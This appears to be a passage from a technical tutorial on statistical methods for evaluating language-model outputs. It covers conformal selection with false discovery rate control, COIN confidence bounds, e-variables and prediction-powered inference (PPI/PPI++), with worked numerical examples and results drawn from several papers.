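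Treating a language model's confidence in its own answers as an accurate probability does not keep wrong selections within the bound. When Gui and colleagues kept the CoQA answers that the model rated at least 1 − α, the share of wrong selections exceeded the limit at every α they tried. A more accurate model would not necessarily fix the problem, since LLaMA-2-13B-chat was more accurate than OPT-13B but also appeared more overconfident.

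The same confidence score is safe to use when the calibration split determines the cutoff. When Gui and colleagues ran their procedure with a predictor that used only the self-evaluation score, the FDR stayed within α. With OPT-13B and a small α, the procedure achieved this by selecting almost no outputs.

A raw confidence cutoff can also be too strict. In *Provable Selective Auto-labeling*, keeping an image classifier's labels whenever its stated confidence was at least 95% led to 2.80% wrong labels, well under the 5% limit. But power was 57.23%, compared with 72.27% with a calibrated cutoff.

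### Results with newer models

OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat are now outdated, so the power figures above are weak evidence about current models. The bound doesn't depend on the model, and researchers have since checked the same rule on newer models.

The largest set of results comes from *Provable Selective Auto-labeling*. Its method, Conformal Labeling, uses the same selection rule as Conformal Alignment, apart from a random term that breaks ties. It divides by the number of unaligned calibration items instead of all of them, which makes the p-values larger, but it also raises the Benjamini–Hochberg limit by the same factor, so the two changes cancel. The main practical difference is that Conformal Labeling uses the model's confidence directly and needs no training split. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs of each experiment for some of the models.

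| Task | Model | Limit α | Wrong before selection | Wrong among selected | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10% | 40.35% | 9.94% | 31.79% |
| Medical exam questions (MedMCQA) | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 10% | 28.90% | 9.91% | 69.96% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Qwen3-32B | 10% | 21.43% | 10.00% | 82.92% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 5% | 6.60% | 4.91% | 94.75% |
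| Harder mathematics (MATH-L5) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 5.96% | 4.72% | 51.43% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 5% | 2.32% | 2.43% | 100.00% |

In most rows, the error among the selected answers is close to the limit. The power figures need more careful interpretation because the benefit of selection varied by task. On the medical questions, selection cut the smaller Llama model's errors from 40% to 10%. On the programming problems it achieved nothing, because the model was already well within the limit and the procedure accepted every answer. On the harder mathematics problems, reducing the error from about 6% to just under 5% meant rejecting nearly half of the correct answers, evidently because the confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

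The same paper reports a baseline called "BH" that has power of only 0.10% on the MATH-500 task in the table. The baseline keeps the larger p-values but doesn't raise the limit to compensate. Its effective limit is 5% of the model's 6.6% error rate, or 0.33%, so it selects almost nothing. Conformal Alignment is a different method, although it also uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compares Conformal Alignment with a new method that picks a threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the error rate among answers that pass it is no more than α. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a set of common-sense questions and α = 0.15, the paper reports power of 0.85 for the new method and 0.49 for Conformal Alignment. However, it counts a run's power as zero if the run's error rate exceeds α. This counts heavily against Conformal Alignment, which limits only the average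 error rate and will exceed α in many runs when that average is close to α. The comparison favours the new method for a team that needs each run to stay within the limit, but it doesn't show how many correct answers each method keeps.

Wang and colleagues also object that Conformal Alignment is slow on large tasks because it compares every test item with the whole calibration set. With the cutoff form, the team can avoid most of that work by sorting all the scores once and reading down the list, keeping two running counts.

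A more serious restriction is that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, whereas a deployed model produces answers one at a time. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) adapts the method to a stream of questions and lets later evidence reverse an acceptance. The researchers tested it with Gui and colleagues' default settings on two question sets, using 400 items for training, 400 for calibration and 200 for testing. The average FDP stayed below the target at every point in the stream. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) describes a version that receives feedback on whether its earlier decisions were right and adds it to the calibration data.

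*SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method outside language models, to fill gaps in medical records. A model estimates missing laboratory results, such as a blood sugar measure for patients with diabetes. An estimate is unacceptable if it is off by more than a set tolerance. The procedure releases only some of the estimates and limits the expected share of unacceptable ones among those released.

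### Limits of the guarantee

The FDR bound applies to the selection as a whole, not to each answer in it. Answers near the cutoff are usually worse than those at the top. In the worked example, moving from the higher cutoff to the lower one adds 11 unread answers and 4 unaligned calibration items. Four out of 199 calibration items correspond to about two out of 100 unread answers, so about 18% of the 11 extra answers are probably unaligned. A team with α = 0.12 would accept the lower cutoff because the estimate for all 45 answers is 11.1%, even though the estimate for the last 11 is about 18%.

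The error within a subgroup can also exceed the limit. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling* breaks down the results for Qwen3-32B on three MMLU subjects, with α = 0.10. The overall error was within the limit, but the error on machine learning questions was above it. Running the procedure separately for each subject solved this, but it leaves fewer calibration items for each one. If the team divided 200 calibration items equally among ten subjects, each would have 20, and at α = 0.10 the procedure would have to select at least 48% of a subject's answers or none.

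The bound doesn't guarantee the error rate of any single run either. In 1,000 repetitions with Qwen3-32B on MMLU, the same researchers found that the share of wrong labels exceeded 10% in 42% of runs with 10 calibration items and in 48% of runs with 1,000. More calibration items didn't make exceeding 10% less likely, but they made the excess much smaller. The worst tenth of runs had more than 21.44% wrong labels with 10 calibration items, compared with 11.44% with 1,000. A team that runs the procedure once with plenty of calibration labels should expect an error rate near α, with almost an even chance of being above it.

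The guarantee is only as meaningful as the alignment scores, which in Gui and colleagues' experiments came from ROUGE-L and CheXbert, not from people reading the outputs. For the reports, the result is that, on average, a share 1 − α of those approved would match a human expert's reading on at least 12 of the 14 labels that CheXbert extracts. Gui and colleagues state this more broadly, writing that this share would match the expert's reading.

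The true error rate could be above or below α, because ROUGE-L rejects some acceptable answers, such as "Kit Kat Klub", while the X-ray criterion can pass a report with a serious mistake. The later tests on language models don't settle this, since they also relied on answer keys, program tests or automatic comparisons of meaning. If the team's own readers label its calibration answers, the bound will apply to what those readers would accept.

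## How prediction error reduces what can be selected

As long as the items are exchangeable, prediction error reduces power but doesn't break the FDR bound. When unaligned outputs get high scores, the procedure has to raise its cutoff to keep the FDR within α, and it misses the aligned outputs that score below the new cutoff. A worse predictor therefore leaves more outputs for people to review, many of them acceptable.

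### The cutoff with unlimited data

Gui and colleagues' Proposition 3.3 gives the power when the calibration split and the set of untested items are both very large. It follows from the cutoff rule given earlier:

[m / (n + 1)] × [1 + U(t)] / S(t) ≤ α

As n grows, (1 + U(t))/(n + 1) approaches the probability that an output is unaligned and scores at least t:

H(t) = P(A ≤ c and Â ≥ t)

As m grows, S(t)/m approaches P(Â ≥ t), the share of all outputs that score at least t. The left side of the rule then becomes H(t)/P(Â ≥ t), which is the share of unaligned outputs among those scoring at least t:

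P(A ≤ c | Â ≥ t) ≤ α

The limiting cutoff t* is the lowest score that satisfies this, and power approaches the share of aligned outputs at or above it:

Power → P(Â ≥ t* | A > c)

Gui and colleagues state the same result in terms of p-values, since H(t) is the limiting p-value of an output with score t. They assume the items are independent draws from one distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. They also require the unaligned share to be strictly below α just above the cutoff, so that small sampling errors can't move the cutoff far.

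### An example with normally distributed scores

Suppose 70% of outputs are aligned, α = 0.10, and predicted scores are normally distributed in each group, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean in the aligned group. If a cutoff passes a fraction a of the aligned outputs and a fraction b of the unaligned ones, the unaligned share of the selection is 0.3b/(0.7a + 0.3b). To keep this share at or below 0.10, a must be at least 3.86 times b.

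When the two means are one standard deviation apart, the AUROC is about 0.76. The lowest cutoff that meets the requirement is 1.27 standard deviations above the unaligned mean, and it passes 39% of the aligned outputs and 10% of the unaligned ones. Out of 1,000 untested outputs, the procedure would release about 275 aligned and 31 unaligned ones. People would have to review the other 694, of which about 425 are aligned.

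When the means are two standard deviations apart, the AUROC is about 0.92 and the cutoff falls to 0.73. Power rises to 90%, and only about 300 outputs go to human review. The error rate among the released outputs is 10% in both cases.

The required ratio of a to b is (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πα), where π is the share of outputs that are aligned. It rises quickly as α or π falls, and this hurts the weaker predictor most:

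| Aligned share π | Limit α | Required a/b | Power at AUROC 0.76 | Power at AUROC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 3.9 | 39% | 90% |
| 70% | 0.05 | 8.1 | 12% | 75% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 6.0 | 21% | 82% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 9.0 | 10% | 73% |

A less accurate model therefore produces fewer aligned outputs, and the procedure finds a smaller fraction of them. This probably explains much of the gap between LLaMA-2-13B-chat and OPT-13B in Gui and colleagues' trivia experiment. If the means were 1.5 standard deviations apart for both models, aligned shares of about three quarters for LLaMA-2-13B-chat and one half for OPT-13B would give powers of 56% and 22% at α = 0.05. The measured powers were half and almost zero. The rest of the gap would have to come from worse predictions for OPT-13B or from the limited number of labels.

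### Small calibration splits

With a finite calibration split, even a good predictor can fail to select anything, because any selection must contain at least m/(α(n + 1)) items, where m is the number of untested items and n is the number of calibration labels. For 500 untested items and α = 0.05, this minimum falls from 323 items with 30 calibration labels to 67 with 150 and 17 with 600.

A high minimum makes the results all-or-nothing. With 30 labels, the procedure can select answers only if no unaligned calibration item scores above the cutoff, because even one would double the minimum to 646, and only 500 answers are available. Suppose 8% of the 323 highest-scoring answers are unaligned. By chance, about a fifth of calibration splits will contain no unaligned item scoring that high. In those runs the team releases 323 answers or more, about 8% of them unaligned, and in all other runs it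 releases none. The average error across all runs is around 2%, which is within the 5% limit, but each run either exceeds that limit or releases nothing.

*Null-Calibrated Conformal Selection via Target-Membership Scores* (Choi, 2026) measures the effect in simulations. Choi's p-value compares an untested item only with the unaligned calibration items and divides by their number plus one, so the smallest possible p-value depends on how many there are. The simulations had 2,000 untested items, a fifth of them aligned, and used α = 0.10. The scores separated aligned from unaligned items well, with means three standard deviations apart before Choi sorted the scores into eight bands. Power was 0.01% with about 20 unaligned calibration items, 62.75% with about 200, and 71.22% with about 800.

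The problem is worse when aligned outputs are rare. When Choi cut the aligned share of the 2,000 items to 5% and kept about 200 unaligned calibration items, power fell to 1.67%. With 199 unaligned calibration items, the procedure must select either at least 100 items or none, and the pool held only about 100 aligned items. The coarse bands and the overlap between the groups also lowered power, but Choi proves that the minimum selection size limits power even with a score that separates the groups perfectly.

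Choi also screened molecules for solubility, using a random forest with an AUROC of 0.90 and the same type of p-value as Conformal Alignment. About a fifth of the 2,000 untested molecules were soluble enough to qualify. As the number of calibration labels increased from 100 to 500, power rose from 6.92% to 14.74% and average error rose from 3.40% to 7.70%, still under the 10% limit. The error with 100 labels was probably low because many runs selected nothing, which counts as zero error.

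### Limiting the error in a single run

The normal example helps explain why almost half the runs with Qwen3-32B went over the limit. With the weaker predictor and 150 calibration labels, only four or five unaligned calibration items would typically score above the ideal cutoff. By chance there might be two or eight, and the procedure would then set its cutoff too low or too high. More labels narrow this variation, but a team that needs protection against exceeding the limit in its own run has to aim for an average error below α.

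COIN, the method that Wang and colleagues compared with Conformal Alignment, does this with a confidence bound. For a given threshold, it counts the calibration answers that pass and the failures among them. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that would still give at least a δ chance of seeing so few failures. With δ = 0.05, 4 failures among 100 passing answers give an upper bound of about 8.9%, and 5 failures give about 10.2%. A team with α = 0.10 could accept a threshold with 4 failures in 100 but not 5. With 1,000 passing answers, it could accept about 84 failures, or 8.4%.

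The normal example gives a rough idea of how much power is lost. With the better predictor and about 200 calibration labels, about 100 labelled answers pass a cutoff at which 4% are unaligned. Power at that cutoff is about 69%, compared with 90% when the team only limits the average to 10%.

COIN starts with a strict threshold and relaxes it for as long as the upper bound stays at or below α. Testing many thresholds usually requires a correction, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that COIN doesn't need one, since the failure rate typically rises as the threshold loosens. If the team fixes the list of thresholds and their order in advance, this assumption isn't necessary. The procedure can end on a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. The list must start at a threshold that enough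 answers pass. With fewer than 29 passing answers, the upper bound is above 10% even with no failures.

COIN's guarantee applies to the long-run failure rate of answers that pass the threshold. The FDP in a particular batch can still exceed α, especially if the batch is small. But the team can apply the threshold to each new answer as it arrives, without waiting for a full batch.

Song and colleagues bound the FDP of the batch itself, using the fact that exchangeability determines how the ranks of calibration and untested items mix, whatever the predictor. In the earlier worked example, the team had 199 calibration items and released 34 of 100 unread answers, all with p-values of at most 0.030. At that cutoff, the expected number of wrong selections is 3, and the number is at most 7 about 97% of the time. If the team had fixed the cutoff in advance, it could say with 95% confidence that at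 most 7 of the 34 (21%) were wrong. The estimate behind the FDR bound was 8.8%.

Song and colleagues bound the FDP at every cutoff at once. They draw n + m random numbers, treat n of them as calibration items and m as untested ones, and count how many of the m would fall below each p-value cutoff. Repeating this many times gives an upper limit on the count at each cutoff, set so that all the limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing each limit by the number of items selected at that cutoff gives an upper bound on the FDP. Because the bounds hold together, a team can look at all of them, pick the selection it prefers, and still rely on the bound for that selection.

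An earlier method by other researchers added the same margin at every cutoff, which is too large for the small p-values where selection takes place. With 100 untested items, a margin of 0.10 would allow for ten extra wrong selections at a cutoff where only three are expected. Song and colleagues let the user shape the envelope to be tighter there. In a test on finding drugs that bind strongly to given proteins, their bounds stayed above the true FDP and were closer to it than the earlier method's.

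### Choosing α after seeing the scores

The ordinary FDR guarantee also requires the team to choose α before looking at the results. Song and colleagues give the example of someone who finds very few items at α = 0.05 and then tries 0.10. The procedure controls the FDR at either level if the person commits to that level in advance, but not if they switch after seeing the results.

Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, allow the choice to come later by replacing p-values with e-variables. An e-variable is a non-negative measure of evidence, and its average is at most 1 when aligned outputs count as zero. Larger values are stronger evidence that an output is aligned. Zhu and Simeone construct theirs from ratios of scores, where a conformal p-value uses only ranks. If the k-th largest value among the m untested items is e₍ₖ₎, selecting the top k items comes with an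 estimated FDP of

α̂ₖ = m / (k × e₍ₖ₎)

The team can compare this estimate for every k and choose the selection that best suits its goal. It might want at least 50 answers with the lowest possible error, or the most correct answers overall. If it wants the most correct answers, 52 answers with an estimated FDP of 15% would be better than 34 with 9%, because it would expect about 44 correct answers instead of 31.

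The ratio of the true FDP to its estimate, α̂ₖ, is guaranteed to average at most 1. In a selection of k items, each unaligned item adds 1/k to the FDP, and dividing by α̂ₖ turns this into e₍ₖ₎/m. Every selected item has an e-value of at least e₍ₖ₎, so this is no more than the item's own e-value divided by m. The ratio is therefore at most the sum of all unaligned items' e-values divided by m, which averages at most 1. This bound doesn't depend on k, so the team can choose k however it likes.

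The flexibility reduces power. Suppose an e-variable equals 1/0.034, or about 29, for items with a conformal p-value of at most 0.034, and zero otherwise. In the worked example, it would select the same 34 answers at α = 0.10 as the ordinary procedure, but it could not make any smaller selection at a stricter α. An e-variable that works for many values of α has to spread the same average of 1 across many cutoffs, so it provides weaker evidence at each one.

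The guarantee doesn't protect individual runs either. It would still hold if half the runs had an FDP of 20% with an estimate of 10%, and the other half had no errors. Zhu and Simeone also show that the average estimate is an upper bound on the FDR, but only approximately. A team that wants to choose its cutoff late and limit the error in its own run needs bounds like Song and colleagues'.

### Recovering power with better scores

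In the normal example, a better ordering of the outputs raised power from 39% to 90% with the same limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about hypothesis tests, shows that the best ordering ranks outputs by their probability of being aligned, which Choi calls the target-membership probability. Among all rules that let through a given share of unaligned outputs, a rule based on this ranking lets through the most aligned ones. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach the same ordering through a likelihood ratio, which is equivalent to ranking outputs by their odds of being unaligned.

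This changes little for a team whose readers only accept or reject answers, because a logistic regression fitted to those labels already estimates the probability of acceptance. The choice of score matters more when readers rate answers on a scale and the predictor estimates an average rating. Suppose an answer needs a rating above 3.5 out of 5 to pass. One kind of answer always gets a 3, while another gets a 5 half the time and a 1 the other half. Both average 3, but the first never passes and the second passes half the time.

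Choi proves that the two scores give the same ranking when the criterion is a minimum value and the outcomes vary equally around every prediction. In Choi's experiments, ranking by probability performed about as well as conventional scores in that case. It performed much better than ranking by the predicted average when the spread of outcomes decided which items met the criterion.

The predicted average can also mislead when the criterion is a range, such as a text that should be neither too easy nor too difficult. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (Hao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows that running a selection for each end of the range and keeping the items that appear in both can break the FDR bound. If each selection contains 100 texts with 10 wrong, and the 40 texts in both include 10 of those errors, then a quarter of the final selection is wrong. The paper's method instead uses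 a single score based on the distance from the predicted value to the ends of the range. In a simulation with a limit of 30%, its average FDP was 28.74%, while the alternatives tested ranged from 20.13% to 37.66%.

A good ranking still needs a cutoff. Qin and colleagues choose it by estimating the FDP on labelled data. They avoid conformal p-values, which they think lose power unnecessarily. Their rule aims for the highest possible power in large samples, but its FDR guarantee also holds only in large samples. Choi found that choosing a cutoff directly in this way could let the FDR exceed its limit when aligned items were rare.

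Choi's null-calibrated p-values have a stronger property than those in Conformal Alignment. For an unaligned output, the probability of a p-value of 0.03 or less is at most 3%, for any sample size. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure bounds the FDR with these p-values if they also satisfy a condition on how they depend on one another. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure doesn't need that condition but is much stricter, dividing α by about 7.5 when there are 1,000 untested items.

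Even with Benjamini–Hochberg, using these p-values can greatly reduce power because the effective limit is only α times the unaligned share of outputs, as with the MATH-500 baseline described earlier. In the normal example, 30% of outputs are unaligned, so a limit of 10% becomes 3%. Power falls from 39% to about 4% with the weaker predictor and from 90% to about 62% with the better one.

Estimating the unaligned share and raising the limit to match recovers most of this loss. Choi tested one such correction, by the statistician John Storey, on simulated data in which 80% of the untested items were unaligned. It raised power from 51.15% to 58.53%, almost the same as using the true share. The gain was modest because the uncorrected limit was already 8%. The correction matters much more for a model that gets most answers right.

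Conformal Alignment avoids this loss and also benefits from what Bai and Jin call a clipped score. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1 and c = 0.5. An ordinary conformal score is the rating minus the prediction. A calibration answer rated 0.8 with a prediction of 0.95 scores −0.15. An untested answer with a prediction of 0.6 is scored as if its rating were 0.5, which gives −0.10. Because −0.15 is lower, the calibration answer is counted and raises the untested answer's p-value, even though the calibration answer is aligned. Clipping excludes every aligned calibration answer from this count. Bai and Jin note that this makes any valid score of this type more powerful.

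After clipping, the main way to gain power is to find a better predictor. Bai and Jin's optimized conformal selection can search for one without violating the bound. Choi points out that the method can pick a good estimate of the probability of being aligned if the candidate predictors include one.

The best ordering changes when some mistakes cost more than others. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) replaces the count of wrong selections with an average loss and gives each selection a reward. If l(x) is an item's expected loss and r(x) its expected reward, the selection with the highest total reward in large samples ranks items by

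(l(x) − α) / r(x)

and takes the lowest values first. Items with an expected loss below α always qualify. The others use up the slack those items leave, and the formula compares how much slack each one uses per unit of reward. With α = 0.10, a report with an expected loss of 0.3 and a reward of 4 scores 0.05. It therefore ranks ahead of a safer report with an expected loss of 0.2 and a reward of 1, which scores 0.10. If the loss is 1 for an unaligned output and 0 for an aligned one, and the reward is 1 for each aligned output, the formula gives the same order as the probability of being aligned.

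## Estimating an average from few labels and many predictions

The team also wants to know what share of its 10,000 answers is acceptable. The average predicted score is precise but can be biased, like the judge's 66% in the earlier example where the true share was 60%, and more predictions don't remove the bias. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) gives a synthetic example in which people would accept 73.3% of a system's answers, but an automatic rater accepts only 70% in the long run. With 5,000 ratings, the true rate is five standard errors away from the rater's average. Scoring another 50,000 answers would only narrow the interval around 70%.

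Real metrics have this problem too. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of translation systems using GEMBA, a metric that prompts a language model for a score. Its 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference only about 30% of the time.

### Correcting the average prediction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the average prediction and uses the labels to correct it. Angelopoulos and four co-authors gave the method its name in 2023. Survey statisticians already knew the same formula as the difference estimator, as Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *No Free Lunch*. With N unlabelled items and n labelled ones, the estimate is

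θ̂ = (mean of Â over the N unlabelled items) + (mean of A − Â over the n labelled items)

Suppose 70% of the answers are aligned. An LLM judge passes 90% of the aligned answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of the unaligned ones (its specificity), so it passes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 69%, of all answers. The team labels 200 answers. In a typical sample, the judge rejects 14 answers that the readers accept and passes 12 that they reject. The mean error is (14 − 12)/200, or 0.01, and adding it to the judge's pass rate gives an estimate of 0.69 + 0.01 = 0.70.

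The estimate is unbiased whatever the quality of the predictor:

E[θ̂] = E[Â] + E[A − Â]
= E[Â] + E[A] − E[Â] = E[A]

This proof requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same distribution. It also requires the team to finalize the predictor before using these labels.

The two averages come from separate items, so their variances add:

Var(θ̂) = σf²/N + σε²/n

Here σf² is the variance of the predicted scores and σε² is the variance of the errors A − Â. With thousands of unlabelled answers, the first term is tiny and most of the uncertainty comes from the errors. In the example, the error is +1 for 7% of answers, −1 for 6% and 0 for the rest, so σε² is 0.13 − 0.01², or about 0.130. The variance of the labels, σA², is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With 200 labels and 9,800 unlabelled answers, PPI has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for the labels alone.

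PPI can also make an estimate less precise. If the predictions vary as much as the labels but are uncorrelated with them, the errors have twice the variance of the labels, so the team would need twice as many labels to get the same precision as without PPI. When predictions and labels vary equally, PPI helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

### Weighting the predictions

PPI++, a refinement also published in 2023, multiplies every prediction by a weight λ:

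θ̂λ = (mean of A, labelled) + λ × [(mean of Â, unlabelled) − (mean of Â, labelled)]

Setting λ = 0 uses the labels alone, and λ = 1 gives PPI. The bracketed term corrects for chance differences between the labelled and unlabelled answers. If the labelled answers have higher predicted scores than the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably contains too many good answers, and the term lowers the estimate. It averages zero over repeated samples, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance.

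Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

Var(θ̂λ) = σA²/n + λ²σf²(1/N + 1/n) − 2λ Cov(A, Â)/n

This is a quadratic in λ. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best weight:

λ* = Cov(A, Â) / [(1 + n/N) σf²]

Putting λ* back into the variance gives

Var(θ̂) = (σA²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(n + N)]

where ρ is the correlation between the predicted scores and the alignment scores. This is never more than σA²/n, the variance with labels alone.

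Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, point out that λ* is essentially the slope of a regression of the labels on the predictions. In the example, the readers would accept 91.3% of the answers that the judge passes and 22.6% of those it rejects. The difference, 0.687, is λ* when unlabelled answers are plentiful. The weight is negative if the judge's scores tend to fall as people's scores rise, and above 1 if the judge's scores are too bunched together.

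### How many labels the predictions save

When N is much larger than n, the fraction N/(n + N) is close to 1, and the variance is about σA²(1 − ρ²)/n. Chen and colleagues derive from this the rule of thumb that predictions with a squared correlation of ρ² reduce the number of labels needed by about that proportion.

For the judge in the example, the covariance is 0.63 − 0.70 × 0.69 = 0.147, because the judge passes and the readers accept 63% of the answers. The squared correlation is

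ρ² = 0.147² / (0.21 × 0.2139) ≈ 0.48

About 208 labels with predictions therefore give the same precision as 400 without them. If the labelled and unlabelled answers total only 10,000, the team needs about 212 labels. PPI with λ = 1 would need about 258, so choosing the weight well saves about 46 labels.

No estimator can do better in large samples if the predictions are the only extra information. With unlimited predictions, the team knows exactly how many answers the judge passes and rejects, but the team still needs labels to find out what share of each group is aligned. The variance within the two groups averages 0.109, which is 52% of the original 0.21, and predictions alone cannot reduce it.

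The same reasoning applies to a judge that gives a score instead of a verdict. The best estimator replaces each score with the average label of answers that have that score. With two possible scores, multiplying by λ does this exactly. With more, the relationship between score and average label may be curved, and multiplying by λ can then miss some of the available saving. An evaluator who knows more about each item, such as the topic of the question, may also beat this limit.

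The rule overstates the saving when unlabelled items are scarce. Chen and colleagues planned a study of the proportions of two types of pancreas cell, with 500 unlabelled cells available. Without predictions, the study would need 785 labels. One predictor had a ρ² of 0.97, so the rule gives about 24. The full formula gives 325, because even perfect predictions for 500 cells can replace at most 500 labels. In simulations with 50 labels, most of the benefit came from the first 500 to 1,000 unlabelled items.

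A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a large saving either. Chen and colleagues' best model for detecting melanoma in skin images had an AUROC of 0.83, but its ρ² was below 0.05 because only 1.8% of the images showed melanoma, so the planned number of labels fell only from 1,334 to 1,296. Rare failures have the same effect in model evaluation. If 98% of the team's answers were aligned, the ρ² of the judge in the example would drop from 0.48 to about 0.10.

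### Problems with few labels

The formula for PPI++ assumes the best possible λ, but the team has to estimate λ from its labels. Mani and colleagues work out what this costs when the scores are normally distributed and unlabelled items are unlimited. PPI++ then beats the labels alone only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

The predictions reduce the variance only if their correlation with the human labels is above 0.24 when there are 20 labels, or above 0.07 when there are 200. If the predictions are worthless, estimating λ from 20 labels increases the variance by about 5%. This loss is small, and a team with a few hundred labels can ignore it.

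On real data, PPI++ can make estimates less accurate. Eyre and Madras used a dataset of over 50,000 prompts and answers from several language models, in which people had marked whether each answer was a refusal. They repeatedly drew a small labelled sample and 1,000 unlabelled answers, and estimated how often each model refused. Compared with using the labels alone, PPI++ cut the average error by about 30% for some models but increased it by as much as 20% for others.

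They suspect that the predictions varied too little in the bad cases. The estimate of λ is a covariance divided by the variance of the predictions, so a small variance magnifies any error in the covariance. In the two cases they plotted, the best λ was similar, but the predictions varied twice as much in the one where PPI++ worked well.

Their first remedy is ridge regression, which adds a positive number α to the denominator:

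λ̂ = Cov(A, Â) / [Var(Â) + α]

This pulls λ towards zero, so a noisy estimate does less damage. Eyre and Madras choose α by cross-validation on the labelled items. Their second remedy fits an S-shaped curve from predictions to labels, with a similar penalty. In the case where PPI++ was 20% worse than the labels alone, both remedies were about 10% better. Across the whole refusal dataset, the remedies reduced the error of the labels-only estimate by more than a quarter at the smallest sample sizes. Relative gains were greatest at around 20 labels. With more labels, ridge regression gave nearly the same results as PPI++. The S-shaped curve got worse when the labelled sample was almost as large as the unlabelled one, until Eyre and Madras scaled the curve down to allow for this.

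The confidence interval is a bigger worry than the estimate. The usual calculation treats the estimated λ as if the team had known it all along, and gives the variance as

(1/n) × [estimated σA² − (estimated covariance)²/σf²]

The term after the minus sign is a square, so it cannot be negative. The interval is therefore narrower than the labels-only interval even when the predictions are random noise. Mani and colleagues tested these intervals on data with predictions from AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels, far above the threshold, but with 20 labels the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

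Estimating λ from the same labels also introduces a bias. For the judge in the example, Mani and colleagues' formula gives a bias of about 1.3 percentage points with 20 labels and 0.13 with 200. These biases are small compared with the standard errors, which are about 7.4 and 2.3 points, so the bias matters less than the narrow intervals.

Cross-fitting λ, as described earlier for predictors, solves both problems. The team estimates λ on each half of its labels, uses each estimate on the other half, and averages the two results. In Mani and colleagues' tests, cross-fitted intervals contained the true value about as often as intervals from labels alone.

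Cross-fitting makes λ noisier because each estimate uses only half the labels. With 20 labels and normally distributed scores, the correlation has to be above 0.35 for the predictions to help. On the AlphaFold data, cross-fitted PPI++ needed about 20 labels to beat using the labels alone, and the ordinary version needed about 10. The ordinary version also tended to have smaller errors. A team that only needs a single best estimate might prefer the ordinary version, perhaps with ridge regression, but one that reports a confidence interval should use cross-fitting.

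More flexible corrections make overfitting worse. Suppose the team has 20 labels, divides the predicted scores into ten bands, and replaces each score with the average label in its band. With two labels per band, the averages follow the labels closely even if the scores are meaningless. The leftover variance is then about half what it should be, so the interval is about 70% as wide as the one from labels alone. Eyre and Madras's curve did well with few labels, but that curve has two parameters and a penalty on large values. A more flexible curve needs more labels, and the team should fit it on labels not used for the correction.

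Small samples also make it hard to judge in advance whether predictions will help. Even when the predictions are unrelated to the labels, the squared correlation in a sample of n averages about 1/(n − 1), so with 20 labels a useless judge appears to save about 5% of the labels. Chen and colleagues found their planning formulas least reliable below about 25 labels.

### Comparing two systems

Evaluators often want to know which of two systems is better, and by how much. If people score both systems' outputs on the same prompts, evaluators can apply PPI++ to the differences in scores. They compute the difference in alignment scores, D = A₁ − A₂, for each labelled prompt, and the difference in predicted scores, G = Â₁ − Â₂, for every prompt, labelled or not. The formulas stay the same, but the saving now depends on the squared correlation between D and G.

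A predictor can track each system's scores well and still fail to predict the differences between the systems. Suppose a judge's score depends only on how easy the question is. Both systems do better on easy questions, so the judge's scores correlate with the scores of both. But the judge gives the two systems the same score on every question, so G is always zero and the predictions save no labels.

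Gao and colleagues' results on translation data show that the share of human labels a metric saves can differ between estimating one system's average and comparing two systems. The data come from WMT, an annual conference that has people rate the output of competing translation systems. For Chinese-to-English translations in 2022, the metric COMET-22 had an average correlation of 0.564 with the human scores of any one system's translations. Squaring this suggests that the metric would save about 32% of the labels needed to estimate one system's average. When Gao and colleagues compared two systems, it saved only 9.3%. For English-to-Chinese translations in 2023, the metric CometKiwi saved more labels in comparisons (18.6%) than the same calculation suggests it would save for one system (about 16%).

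Gao and colleagues call the share of labels saved when comparing systems the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. For each pair of systems, they compute the correlation between the human and metric score differences across all labelled inputs, and square it. The ratio is the average of these squares over all pairs. A ratio of 0.1 means that 900 labelled inputs with predictions give about the same precision as 1,000 without them, provided there are plenty of unlabelled inputs. The table shows their results for several metrics on three WMT datasets.

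| Metric | Chinese–English, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2023 | Japanese–English, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best metric in each dataset | 0.093 (COMET-22) | 0.186 (CometKiwi) | 0.101 (CometKiwi-XXL) |
| CometKiwi | 0.067 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.051 | 0.140 | 0.093 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.030 | 0.123 | 0.066 |

Even the best metrics saved less than a fifth of the labels. BLEU, an older metric that counts shared word sequences, saved 0.5% on the Chinese–English data and 0.3% on the English–Chinese data. A random baseline on the English–Chinese data scored 0.001, the score expected by chance with 1,098 inputs.

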